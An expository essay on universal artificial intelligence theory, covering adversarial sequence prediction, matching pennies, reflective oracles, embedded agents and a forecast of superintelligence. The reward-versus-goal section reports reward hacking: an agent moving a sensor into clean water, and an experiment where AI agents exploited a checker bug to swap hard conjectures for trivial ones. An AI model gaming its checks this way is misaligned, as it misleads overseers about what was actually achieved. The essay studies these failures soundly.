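The simplest game for testing this is matching pennies. In each round, two players choose 0 or 1 at the same time. One player, the predictor, wins if the bits are equal, and the other, the evader, wins if they differ. Both can see all earlier moves. If the predictor follows the majority rule from the earlier example, an evader that plays 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on wins every round. Against an evader that always plays 1, the same predictor loses only the first round.

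### An arms race in computing

Hibbard (2008), in *Adversarial Sequence Prediction*, proved the result behind his later intelligence measure. For any computable, increasing time limit f, one predictor works against every evader that keeps within the limit, and from some point on it guesses all of that evader's moves correctly. It works like Legg's short predictor. To guess bit n + 1, it runs every evader program of up to n bits for up to f(n + 1) steps, then guesses the next bit of the first one that matches the evader's moves so far. The only difference is that it also gives each simulated program its past guesses, because evaders react to them. It doesn't need to know its next guess in advance, because the evader chooses its next bit without seeing that guess.

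Applying the same method to predictor programs and reversing the answer produces an evader that eventually escapes every predictor within the limit. In either role, a player with enough computing power to simulate all its possible opponents wins every round from some point on.

The winning predictor needs far more computing than its opponents. By round 20 it may have to run about a million programs, which exceeds the limit it imposes on them. An evader with a higher limit can defeat it, a predictor with a still higher limit can defeat that evader, and so on, so Hibbard calls the game "a computational resources arms race". A player that has its opponent's code can avoid most of this computing, because it needs to run only that one program and then copy or reverse the answer, as in the diagonal construction.

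No physical computer could have the advantage that the proof requires. Hibbard cites Seth Lloyd's estimate that the universe has performed at most 10¹²⁰ elementary operations in its history. The limit f(n) = 2ⁿ passes that number at about n = 400. The predictor for this limit could therefore learn any sequence the universe can generate, but no computer in the universe could run it.

Hibbard used simulations to test whether the arms race also occurs between modest programs. Each player learned its opponent's behaviour with a lookup table, which stored past sequences of play up to whatever length would fit. The table's size represented the player's computing resources. Both tables normally started at the same size, and each grew when its player won a round and shrank when its player lost. Occasional random moves kept the runs from being identical. Over a broad range of settings, one player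 eventually gained all the computing resources and kept them. When Hibbard made the random moves more frequent, neither player could do so.

The simulations show that the contest is unstable if winning brings more computing. They don't show how much a larger table helps when table sizes stay fixed, because under the rules every win led to a larger table. Hibbard nevertheless suggests, without offering data, that the same arms race in financial markets and other economic competition is a reasonable explanation for growing income inequality.

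### Why two programs cannot simulate each other

Suppose the predictor chooses each bit by running the evader's program to the end and copying its answer, while the evader runs the predictor's program to the end and reverses its answer. Each program must finish the other's computation before it can answer, so each would need more steps than the other. That is impossible, so neither program ever answers, and the predictor runs the evader, which runs the predictor, and so on forever.

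In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor give an example of this from William Goldman's *The Princess Bride*. Vizzini tries to work out which of two cups Westley has poisoned by considering what Westley thinks Vizzini thinks about Westley.

If there is a deadline, at least one of the simulations has to stop early. Suppose each player has a million steps per move. An evader that uses all of them is safe from a predictor that simulates it step by step, because the predictor would need slightly more than a million. But this protects the evader only from simulation. If it spends a million steps and then plays 0 every time, a predictor that looks only at past moves will soon beat it.

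No shortcut can make both players' predictions right either. If both were right, the predictor would choose its bit y to equal the evader's bit x, and the evader would choose x = 1 − y. Then x would equal 1 − x, which is impossible for a bit.

In *The IMP game*, Brand and Dowe (2016) study a version of iterated matching pennies (IMP) in which each player chooses a program in advance. The players may choose their programs at random, but the programs are deterministic and always halt. Brand and Dowe prove that this game has no Nash equilibrium, which is a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only its own.

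The proof works because any probability distribution over programs gives nearly all its weight to finitely many of them. Suppose the evader has a 99 per cent chance of choosing one of 1,000 particular programs. The predictor stores those programs and uses the first to make predictions until one is wrong, then switches to the second, and so on. With a probability of at least 99 per cent, it loses fewer than 1,000 rounds and wins all the others. An evader can use the same method against any distribution over predictors by doing the opposite of what the stored program predicts. So whichever player knows how the other chooses its program has the advantage.

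The symmetry disappears if programs may run forever and a program that never answers counts as playing 0. Brand and Dowe show that one predictor then loses only finitely many rounds against any evader. It numbers all programs and, after d mistakes, runs program d. If that program never answers, neither does the predictor, so both play 0 and the predictor wins the round. The evader can't use the same method, because it would have to play 1 whenever the program it is running never answers. However, nobody could referee such a match, because deciding who won a round might require solving the halting problem.

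### The most that an opponent can win

A player who tosses a fair coin for every move in matching pennies wins half the rounds on average, whatever the opponent does. If the opponent plays 1 with probability q, the bits match with probability

½ · q + ½ · (1 − q) = ½

Even AIXI could win no more than half its rounds against the coin on average. Over 1,000 rounds, AIXI or any other player would have about a 95 per cent chance of winning between 469 and 531.

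The coin must be genuinely random, or at least unpredictable to the opponent. Hibbard notes that an opponent with enough computing power can defeat a pseudo-random generator, a program whose output only looks random. In practice, the opponent may not have enough. If the generator starts from a secret 128-bit number, trying every possibility at 10¹⁸ per second would take about ten trillion years, although a flaw in the generator might allow a faster attack.

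Randomness cannot raise the highest Legg-Hutter score that an agent can reach, but it can matter a great deal in a match between two agents. An opponent with enough computing power beats any deterministic program in nearly every round, but it beats an agent that picks its moves by flipping a coin in only half of them.

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every such game with two players and finitely many strategies has a value, an average result that each player can guarantee against any opponent. In matching pennies, the value for the predictor is winning half the rounds, and the other player can keep the predictor from averaging more by flipping a coin. No opponent, however intelligent, can do better on average than the value against a player whose strategy guarantees it.

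A more intelligent player can win more than half its rounds on average only if its opponent departs from tossing a fair coin. If an evader chooses randomly but plays 1 with 60 per cent probability, the best predictor always guesses 1 and wins 60 per cent of rounds. The extra 10 percentage points come from the evader's bias. A player that tosses a fair coin can't exploit such a bias, and wins only half its rounds even against an evader that always plays 1.

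In tic-tac-toe, perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. The game has only about 5,500 possible positions, so a table giving a good move for each one fits into a few kilobytes. A program that can only look up moves in this table never loses to any opponent, including AIXI. Similarly, in the version of Kuhn poker used to test MC-AIXI-CTW, the opponent's equilibrium strategy limits every agent to an average gain of 1/18 per round.

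How much these limits matter in practice depends on how hard it is to find and carry out the strategy that guarantees the value. In matching pennies a player can flip a coin, and in tic-tac-toe a player can follow a small table of moves. Chess and Go also have values, but no existing player can play either game perfectly, so a stronger player can still profit from a weaker one's mistakes, as AlphaGo did against Lee Sedol. The limits also apply only within the rules of the game, so they don't cover a version of matching pennies in which one player sees the other's coin before choosing and can win every round.

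### When AIXI meets AIXI

If AIXI's opponent is a program, the game and the opponent together form a computable environment. AIXI's mixture gives this environment some weight, so AIXI learns to predict the results of the moves it makes. If the opponent is another AIXI, the environment is not computable, so the mixture gives it no weight and the guarantee does not apply.

Adding more environments to the mixture doesn't by itself solve the problem. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) points out that a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the environments it considers. A larger mixture therefore usually needs a more powerful agent, and if two copies of that agent interact, each is again outside the class of environments the other considers.

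In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a known game forever, each maximising expected reward given their beliefs about the others. They proved that the players eventually come close to an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than ε by changing strategy. The proof requires each player's beliefs to contain a "grain of truth", for example by giving positive probability to the strategies the others are using. The grain-of-truth problem, named after this condition, is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best strategies for players who are uncertain which members of the class they face.

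Small classes of this kind are easy to find. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each earns 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 1 and the other player 0. The players repeat the game and consider only strategies that cooperate until some step t (which may be infinite) or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. A player who expects the other to defect at step 50 may do best by defecting at step 49, which is another strategy in the class. So the class contains a grain of truth. Two such players either cooperate forever or eventually both defect forever. But if the class also includes tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, the best reply to some beliefs is no longer in the class.

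No prior can give every strategy a positive probability, because there are uncountably many. Restricting the prior to computable strategies leaves out the best reply to a mixture of all of them, since that reply is not computable.

Matching pennies is another difficult case. Two players who both predict well are in equilibrium only if they randomise, but a player who maximises expected reward has a reason to randomise only if both moves have exactly the same value. Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed that adding a small random amount to the payoffs makes exact ties almost never occur. The players then don't randomise, and they fail to learn to predict each other.

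### Reflective oracles

Leike and colleagues solve the problem with a reflective oracle, which is also used in the theory of AIQI. Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced it in 2015. The oracle answers questions of the form "Does program T, given input x, output 1 with a probability greater than p?", and T may itself query the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. It has similar freedom over programs that may fail to halt.

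This freedom prevents a contradiction. Consider a program that queries the oracle on whether the program itself will output 1 with probability above ½, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Let q be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If 1 − q were above ½, the oracle would always have to answer yes, but then the program would never output 1. If 1 − q were below ½, the oracle would always have to answer no, but then the program would always output 1. The only consistent possibility is q = ½, so the oracle in effect tosses a fair coin. If the program tried to find the answer by ordinary simulation instead, it would run forever.

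The oracle also deals with ties between actions, the obstacle to making AIXI limit computable. To choose between actions A and B, the agent asks about a program that outputs 1 with probability

(V(A) − V(B) + 1)/2

where V(A) and V(B) are the values of the two actions. If A is worth 0.6 and B is worth 0.5, the probability is 0.55. The agent asks whether it is greater than ½, the oracle has to say yes, and the agent takes A. If the two values are equal, the oracle may give either answer, and either action is optimal.

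Leike and colleagues then replace AIXI's class of environments with those generated by programs that can consult the oracle. The mixture of these environments is also in the class, and a program that can consult the oracle can act optimally in the mixture. Such an agent can therefore give positive weight to an environment that contains other agents as powerful as itself.

They also prove that some reflective oracle is limit computable. In round k, their procedure proposes probabilities for the answers to the first k questions, in multiples of 2⁻ᵏ. It then runs the programs in those questions for k steps to check that their behaviour so far is consistent with the proposed answers. If it is, the next round adds another question and makes the probabilities more precise. If no consistent extension exists, the procedure returns to an earlier round and tries different probabilities. Each round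 has finitely many options, so the procedure returns to it only finitely often, and the answers converge.

Wyeth and colleagues extend this work and fill a gap in it. The 2016 paper had inferred from Kalai and Lehrer's theorem that Bayesian agents converge in a known game, but had not explicitly constructed the class of strategies that the theorem needs. With that construction, the results are as follows:

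| What the agents know | Type of agent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The game and each other's strategies | Optimal | A Nash equilibrium exists that programs with the oracle can play |
| A repeated game, but not the strategies | Bayesian | Play comes close to an ε-Nash equilibrium |
| Neither the game nor the strategies | Bayesian | The agents may never reach an equilibrium |
| Neither the game nor the strategies | Thompson sampling | The probability that each agent is within ε of its best reply tends to 1 |

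If two Bayesian agents know that they are playing matching pennies and care about little beyond the next round, they end up choosing each bit about half the time. Each then wins about half the rounds, which is the value of the game, so neither gains an advantage even though each can reason about the other without limit.

Leike and colleagues use the dogmatic prior to give an example in which agents that don't know the game fail to reach an equilibrium, even though both agents' priors contain a grain of truth. The predictor plays 0, 0, 1 over and over, and the evader always plays 0, so the predictor wins two thirds of the rounds. Either agent could win every round by changing its strategy, the predictor by always playing 0 and the evader by repeating 1, 1, 0. But because of its prior, each agent is nearly certain that any departure from its present strategy would end all future reward, so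 neither tries.

Agents that use Thompson sampling avoid this failure because they keep exploring. They don't need to know at the start that other agents exist. Their strategies can be limit computable, and the result covers every computable game with finitely many players. But the agents generally learn good replies only for situations that arise.

The earlier impossibility results don't apply to this theory. Foster and Young's argument relies on arbitrary random changes to payoffs, which the class doesn't allow because it is countable. John Nachbar's theorem assumes that every strategy that randomises has a deterministic counterpart in the class, but some strategies that use the oracle have none.

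The weakest assumption is that all the agents use the same oracle. Many reflective oracles exist, and they may give different answers where the definition doesn't determine one. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for real agents, though they speculate that it may be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. Also, a limit-computable strategy that has to stop at a deadline becomes an ordinary program, which a faster opponent can simulate.

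### Agents that predict themselves

In the theory so far, an agent treats its own choice as independent of what the others do. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Alexander Meulemans and colleagues drop this assumption. Their agents consider whole universes that contain both the agent and its environment, and they predict their own actions as well as their percepts. An agent can then use what it learns about itself as evidence about other agents.

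The difference shows in a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of the same program. An agent that takes the copy's choice as fixed does better by defecting, because it earns 1 instead of 0.6 if the copy cooperates and 0.2 instead of 0 if the copy defects. Both copies therefore defect and earn 0.2 each. Philosophers call this causal decision theory, because it counts only what an action causes. An embedded agent expects its copy to choose as it does, so it compares 0.6 for cooperating with 0.2 for defecting, and cooperates. This is evidential decision theory, which also counts what an action indicates about the rest of the world.

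Meulemans and colleagues argue that a preference for simple universes leads naturally to this kind of reasoning. If two agents run the same 1,000-bit program, describing both takes little more than 1,000 bits, while describing two unrelated programs of that length takes about 2,000. A universe with two copies therefore has more prior weight than any particular universe with two unrelated agents. They prove that under such a prior, an agent's policy and its environment always carry some information about each other.

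If the agents' beliefs contain a grain of truth, the agents provably converge to an approximate "subjective embedded equilibrium". Each agent's policy is then nearly optimal given its beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions relate to those of others. A class of universes built with reflective oracles satisfies the grain-of-truth condition and includes all computable universes. The result is weaker than convergence to a Nash equilibrium, because an agent may be wrong about what would follow from actions it doesn't take.

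Such an agent can also lose a match through a false belief. If it mistakes a program that always defects for a copy of itself, it cooperates and earns 0 while the defector earns 1. But two defectors earn only 0.2 each when they meet, while two embedded agents that recognise each other earn 0.6 each. Because the prisoner's dilemma is not zero-sum, an agent that never earns less than its opponent can still earn less overall than one that sometimes does.

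## Judging the claim that smarter agents dominate weaker ones

People often say that a smarter agent will dominate a weaker one, or that AIXI would outperform everything else. Such a claim may be true in one sense and false in another, and people may cite a theorem about one sense in support of the other. Four questions help to sort this out:

1. Does "beats" mean on average, in a particular environment, or head to head?
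2. Which environments count, and with what weights?
3. What budget does each agent have?
4. How large is the advantage?

The budget includes computing time, memory, program length and data. It matters because not every program can be improved on once program length is capped. There are only finitely many programs of up to a million bits, so at least one has the highest Legg-Hutter score among them. Some program beats it on average, but that program has to be longer than a million bits.

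These questions can be applied to Hutter's claim, in a 2012 survey, that AIXI could learn any learnable task and would "likely" do so better than any other unbiased agent. AIXI is optimal on average over many environments, whereas learning a task means eventually doing well in one. Orseau proved that AIXI sometimes stops exploring too early, so there are tasks that another agent would learn and AIXI would not. The claim is safer if "learnable" refers to a whole class of environments that a single policy can master, because Hutter's theorem covers a Bayesian agent built for such a class. Calling an agent "unbiased" ignores the choice of weights, because every universal machine favours some environments over others. AIXI has unlimited computing power, and Hutter gives no figure for its advantage.

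### From AIXI to superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues connect AIXI to a forecast about real machines. They define AGI as a system about as capable as the median human on most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence, or ASI, must outperform large groups of experts in virtually every field. As a rough standard, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably outperform them in perhaps a tenth of the time. They limit the experts to 2010 technology because people with unlimited access to new technology could pass any test by first building a superintelligence and asking it for the answer.

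Their argument combines mathematical results with extrapolation and judgement:

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| No agent has a higher Legg-Hutter score than AIXI | Theorem that follows from the definitions |
| Programs can approach AIXI's score with more computing | Theorem about exhaustive search, which is impractical |
| Large networks trained to predict, with planning added, approximate the same ideal | Conjecture with some theoretical support |
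| Available computing will keep growing quickly | Extrapolation from the past decade |
| Large groups of human-level systems would exceed human abilities | Judgement, described as likely |
| Progress will not stop at the human level | Judgement, held with low confidence |

Genewein and colleagues write that some algorithms are guaranteed to improve with more computing. As with the n-bit agents, this is true of the guaranteed score but not always of the actual one. For example, a program could spend a fixed time before acting on listing policies stored as finite tables and calculating lower bounds on their scores, then follow the policy with the highest bound from then on. A longer search never lowers the highest bound, which approaches AIXI's score as the search time grows, but the program may end up choosing a policy whose actual score is lower.

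Genewein and colleagues concede that brute-force methods need very rapidly growing computing to achieve linear gains. The running time of AIXItl, for example, doubles with each extra bit of program length. The group estimates that effective computing grows about tenfold a year. Each year a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing, investment grows 2.5 times, and algorithms become 3 times as efficient. The product is 11.25, which they round down. Ten years of such growth would multiply computing by ten billion, but this would extend an exhaustive search by only 33 bits of program length, about the space needed to store four characters of text.

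Practical systems avoid exhaustive search by building in assumptions about which possibilities are worth considering. Strong chess engines, for example, search only a small part of the game tree. But an assumption that makes the search feasible may also limit how well the system can perform, however much computing it gets. Genewein and colleagues therefore expect progress in practice to require new ideas as well as more computing. They also say that today's models soon stop improving as they get more computing time per question.

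Their theoretical case for current methods draws on work described earlier. Self-AIXI and AIQI suggest that an agent could do most of what AIXI does by predicting, and networks trained on the output of random programs can in principle approach universal prediction. On this view, a network trained to predict text from the internet is a limited approximation of Solomonoff's predictor, and developers can add planning to make it an agent. The argument assumes large enough networks and good enough training methods. Genewein and colleagues call such arguments "neither complete nor conclusive".

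We can't tell from the theorems where humans fall on the scale. The gap between a human's score and AIXI's may be large or small, and its size depends on the universal machine. The reasons to expect machines to pass the human level come instead from the properties of digital computers. Engineers can copy a program together with everything it has learned, run it faster, give it more memory and pool the experience of many copies. Even if individual systems stalled at the human level, growth in computing would let people run more of them. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of running AI systems could grow about 25-fold a year. They think large enough groups would probably be superhuman, at least quantitatively, but they leave open which tasks a group can do better than its members.

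They conclude that progress is unlikely to stop exactly at the human level, because that would require several obstacles to prove insurmountable. They think it more likely, with low confidence, that progress will either level off below the human level or continue fairly smoothly to a weak form of superintelligence. This claim is weaker than a prediction of superintelligence, since it allows for a plateau below the human level.

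One of the obstacles is that current systems may be unable to form concepts that people don't already have, because they learn mainly from what people have written. Genewein and colleagues call this the abstraction barrier. They think a model trained on as much text as current ones, but with only the science known before Newton, would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity. They grant that the barrier lends some support to the idea of a stall at the human level, though groups of systems might still get past it.

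The theorem about AIXI also uses different weights from the forecast, since it averages over all computable environments and the forecast is about tasks that matter to people. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that this average may be the wrong measure for building useful systems in our world. They note that a specialised algorithm, such as a large trained network, may do better than AIXI on a particular benchmark. AIXI is guaranteed to overtake it only once the tasks are broad enough. Counting only tasks of human interest would remove many of AIXI's guarantees, because changing the weights generally changes the optimal agent. A less drastic option is to keep all the environments and choose a universal machine that gives more weight to the relevant ones.

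A fair comparison also has to give both sides the same data. AIXI is a learning algorithm that starts without any experience, while a trained language model has already learned from a huge amount of text. The model could answer a question in English at once, but a new AIXI would not know the language. Genewein and colleagues therefore say we should compare a trained model with an AIXI that has received the same training data.

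They also stress that a superintelligence would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful. No signal travels faster than light, many experiments take a fixed amount of time, and measurements have limited precision. A finite region with finite energy can also hold only a limited amount of information. Machines there could store only finitely many different programs, so the endless series of better agents could not continue.

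But such limits rarely settle what a superintelligence could do. Perfect chess probably requires an infeasible search, yet programs play very strong chess with modest computing power. It may be impossible to know whether a hard problem has a good approximate solution that takes little computation until someone finds one and runs it. The size of a superintelligence's advantage is therefore uncertain for most tasks, although in some games it has a known cap.

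The advantage is also hard to measure, because human experts can't serve as the standard of comparison for systems that exceed them. Genewein and colleagues regard a practical test of general superhuman ability as an unsolved problem. One option they mention is to have systems compete in zero-sum games, which is how people already rate chess engines. However, the system that wins those games may not be the one that does better on average over many tasks.

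### Maximising reward and achieving a goal

One participant in an online discussion of AIXI claimed that it is the best possible agent for maximising any utility function, apart from a constant. A utility function scores each outcome by how desirable it is. Another participant objected that AIXI maximises only a reward signal it receives through its senses, and the first accepted the correction.

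Suppose the goal is a clean lake, and the reward comes from a sensor in the water. An agent can earn the maximum reward by cleaning the lake or by putting the sensor in a bucket of clean water. AIXI compares only expected rewards, so it will choose the bucket if that brings the reward sooner. A simple program that only removes rubbish would then beat AIXI at achieving the goal, even though AIXI earns more reward.

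Defining the utility function over the lake itself doesn't fix this, because AIXI's hypotheses are arbitrary programs. Two programs may predict the same sensor readings but represent the lake in completely different ways, or not represent it at all, so no fixed rule can pick out the lake in all of them. Replacing the reward with some other function of the agent's observations would still leave the agent maximising a function of what it observes rather than of the state of the world.

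The corrected claim is that AIXI is optimal at maximising a function of its observations if it has unlimited computing power and a halting oracle, its environment is computable and separate from it, and it starts with the right prior. The phrase "apart from a constant" is misleading because the dogmatic prior can keep an agent from ever trying the better action.

Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which this gap between reward and goal appeared. A group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference, and an automated checker judged their proofs. One agent found a bug that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. The trick spread through the group, although some agents objected and tried to alert the organisers. The agents that cheated succeeded by the checker's measure but had not proved the conjectures.

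Legg discusses the same weakness in *Machine Super Intelligence*. He suggests that a more accurate framework would have three parts: the agent, the environment, and a separate goal system that interprets the state of the environment and gives out rewards. But for simplicity, he puts the goal system inside the environment. He adds that the framework would be meaningless if the agent had complete control over its rewards, because the perfect agent would give itself the maximum reward forever, which he compares to a person taking the perfect drug.

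### What Legg concluded about computable agents

Legg thought that attempts to turn AIXI and Solomonoff's method into practical algorithms had produced only "a mere shadow of their original founding theory". In his thesis, he asks whether researchers had just not found the right approach or faced a more basic obstacle, and he argues that there are basic obstacles. A predictor that learns every sequence up to a high complexity must itself be complex, so he sees no hope for a prediction algorithm that is both extremely general and fairly simple. Beyond some level of complexity, nobody can prove how powerful such a predictor is. Legg expects these results to limit the design and analysis of powerful AI in general.

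The four questions narrow this conclusion. Legg's standard is success on every sequence of a class, so a single failure disqualifies a predictor. The standard gives the sequences no weights, and among predictors that succeed, it compares only program length. Under a weighted average, failing on a few rare sequences would barely lower a predictor's score. The sequences that require a complex predictor also take an extremely long time to generate. Legg's results therefore don't show that an agent has to be complex to do well on the tasks people care about. They also don't show that a complex agent is powerful, since adding random bits can make a useless program arbitrarily complex.

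Legg also answers critics who argue from the "no free lunch" theorem that no general ranking of agents is possible. The theorem, by David Wolpert and William Macready, implies that all search algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all problems with equal weight. Legg replies that it doesn't apply to his score, which gives simple environments more weight. But he thought it conceivable that a more general theorem of this kind could cap the scores of computable agents below AIXI's. The density theorem in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* later ruled this out.

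The agents in that proof act from huge tables, which raises the question of whether they are intelligent at all. The philosopher Ned Block asked this in 1981 about a machine that passes the Turing test by looking up its answers in an enormous table. Legg responds that if an agent succeeds in a wide range of environments, whether it uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table doesn't affect its score. So the agent that the proof calls better performs better, but it need not be "smarter" in the everyday sense of using a better method. Someone who thinks intelligence means doing well with limited resources would have to include those limits in the score. For practical tests, Legg suggests counting the running time of the programs that generate the environments, to make the environments' weights computable, but the agent's own efficiency would still not affect its score.

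Legg also separates intelligence from the means to use it. The physicist Stephen Hawking, without his motorised wheelchair and speech computer, could have achieved few goals, but he would still have been highly intelligent. For this reason, Legg says, a measurement has to specify how the test was set up. A smarter agent may lose to a weaker one simply because it has less equipment.

### When the agent is part of the world

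Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game. The player sees the screen and presses buttons, but nothing in the game can change how the player thinks. Similarly, the environment can affect AIXI's observations and rewards but cannot overwrite its policy. A real agent, however, runs on hardware that obeys the same physical laws as everything around it. Its environment can damage, copy or reprogram it, and other agents may use the energy and materials it needs.

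This affects comparisons between agents even when neither attacks the other. In AIXI's framework, the environment waits until the agent has chosen an action. Suppose one program controlling a car needs two seconds to find the best way to brake, while another takes a tenth of a second to find an adequate one. At 30 metres per second, the car travels 60 metres before the first program acts and 3 metres before the second does. The first program has the better policy, but the second may be better at controlling a moving car. A weaker agent that controls a stronger one's power supply can also switch it off, whatever their Legg-Hutter scores. The theorems about AIXI do not cover such cases, because they compare fixed policies that nothing can slow down or stop.

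The most direct way to put AIXI inside its world is to use the same programs to predict both its actions and its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter call this version joint AIXI. It uses Solomonoff's distribution over whole histories, so its own actions count as evidence about which program is running the world. Suppose an agent considers two programs equally likely. One predicts that the agent will take action A with probability 0.9 and rewards A with 1. The other predicts A with probability 0.1 and rewards it with 0. AIXI would expect 0.5 from taking A, because it doesn't treat its own choice as evidence about which program is true. Joint AIXI would expect 0.9, because taking A makes the first program nine times as likely as the second.

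Researchers had generally assumed, without proof, that this version fails. Wyeth and Hutter tested the assumption on one of the simplest possible environments, in which every action is 0 or 1 and the reward equals the action. AIXI's mixture soon learns this rule. Wyeth and Hutter adapted an earlier theorem about prediction to show that, for some sequences of actions, the joint mixture never permanently assigns high probability to the next reward matching the action. The joint mixture therefore does not dominate AIXI's in the mathematical sense.

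This proves less than it may seem to, because the troublesome action sequences are not computable and Wyeth and Hutter assume that an adversary picks them. They don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence itself. The problem also disappears in deterministic computable environments if one rescales the mixture's predictions at each step so that they add up to 1. The predictions then become correct whatever actions the agent takes, provided the environment never stops. Wyeth and Hutter think this result is unlikely to extend to random environments, but the question is open.

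Wyeth and Hutter prefer the version of AIXI that uses reflective oracles, which belongs to its own class of environments and so can regard its actions as the output of a program like any other. But they note that this agent still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would treat improvements to itself. Orseau and Mark Ring went further and described an agent that is just a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the world. Wyeth and Hutter think this description may capture every problem of being embedded but assumes too little to be a useful theory of intelligence.

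*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) starts from limited capacity instead. It uses Conway's Game of Life as an example of a world. The game is an infinite grid of black and white cells, in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. This rule can carry out any computation, so a finite group of cells can act as an agent, with separate cells for its inputs, memory and outputs. The grid can contain an agent of any finite size but always has more capacity than the agent, so building a bigger agent never removes the constraint. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent can in principle have more capacity than its environment.

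Lewandowski and colleagues then propose a goal for such agents called interactivity. An agent has high interactivity if its future behaviour is complex but it can predict that behaviour well from its past experience. They prove that capacity limits interactivity, because the agent has to divide its capacity between making its behaviour more complex and making it more predictable. An agent that stops learning is suboptimal by this measure, however large it is. By contrast, AIXI can stop learning in the example with two buttons once further experiments no longer seem worthwhile. The difference comes partly from the goal, since interactivity directly rewards continued learning, while an agent that maximises an ordinary reward might have no reason to keep changing.

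Lewandowski and colleagues also measured interactivity in neural networks, as how much an agent reduces its prediction error by continuing to learn. Deep linear networks, whose layers only add and multiply by fixed weights between updates, sustained more interactivity as their capacity grew. Deep nonlinear networks, the kind that most modern AI systems use, did not sustain it well. Even by this measure, which was designed for agents smaller than their world, the benefit of extra capacity depended on how the agent used it.
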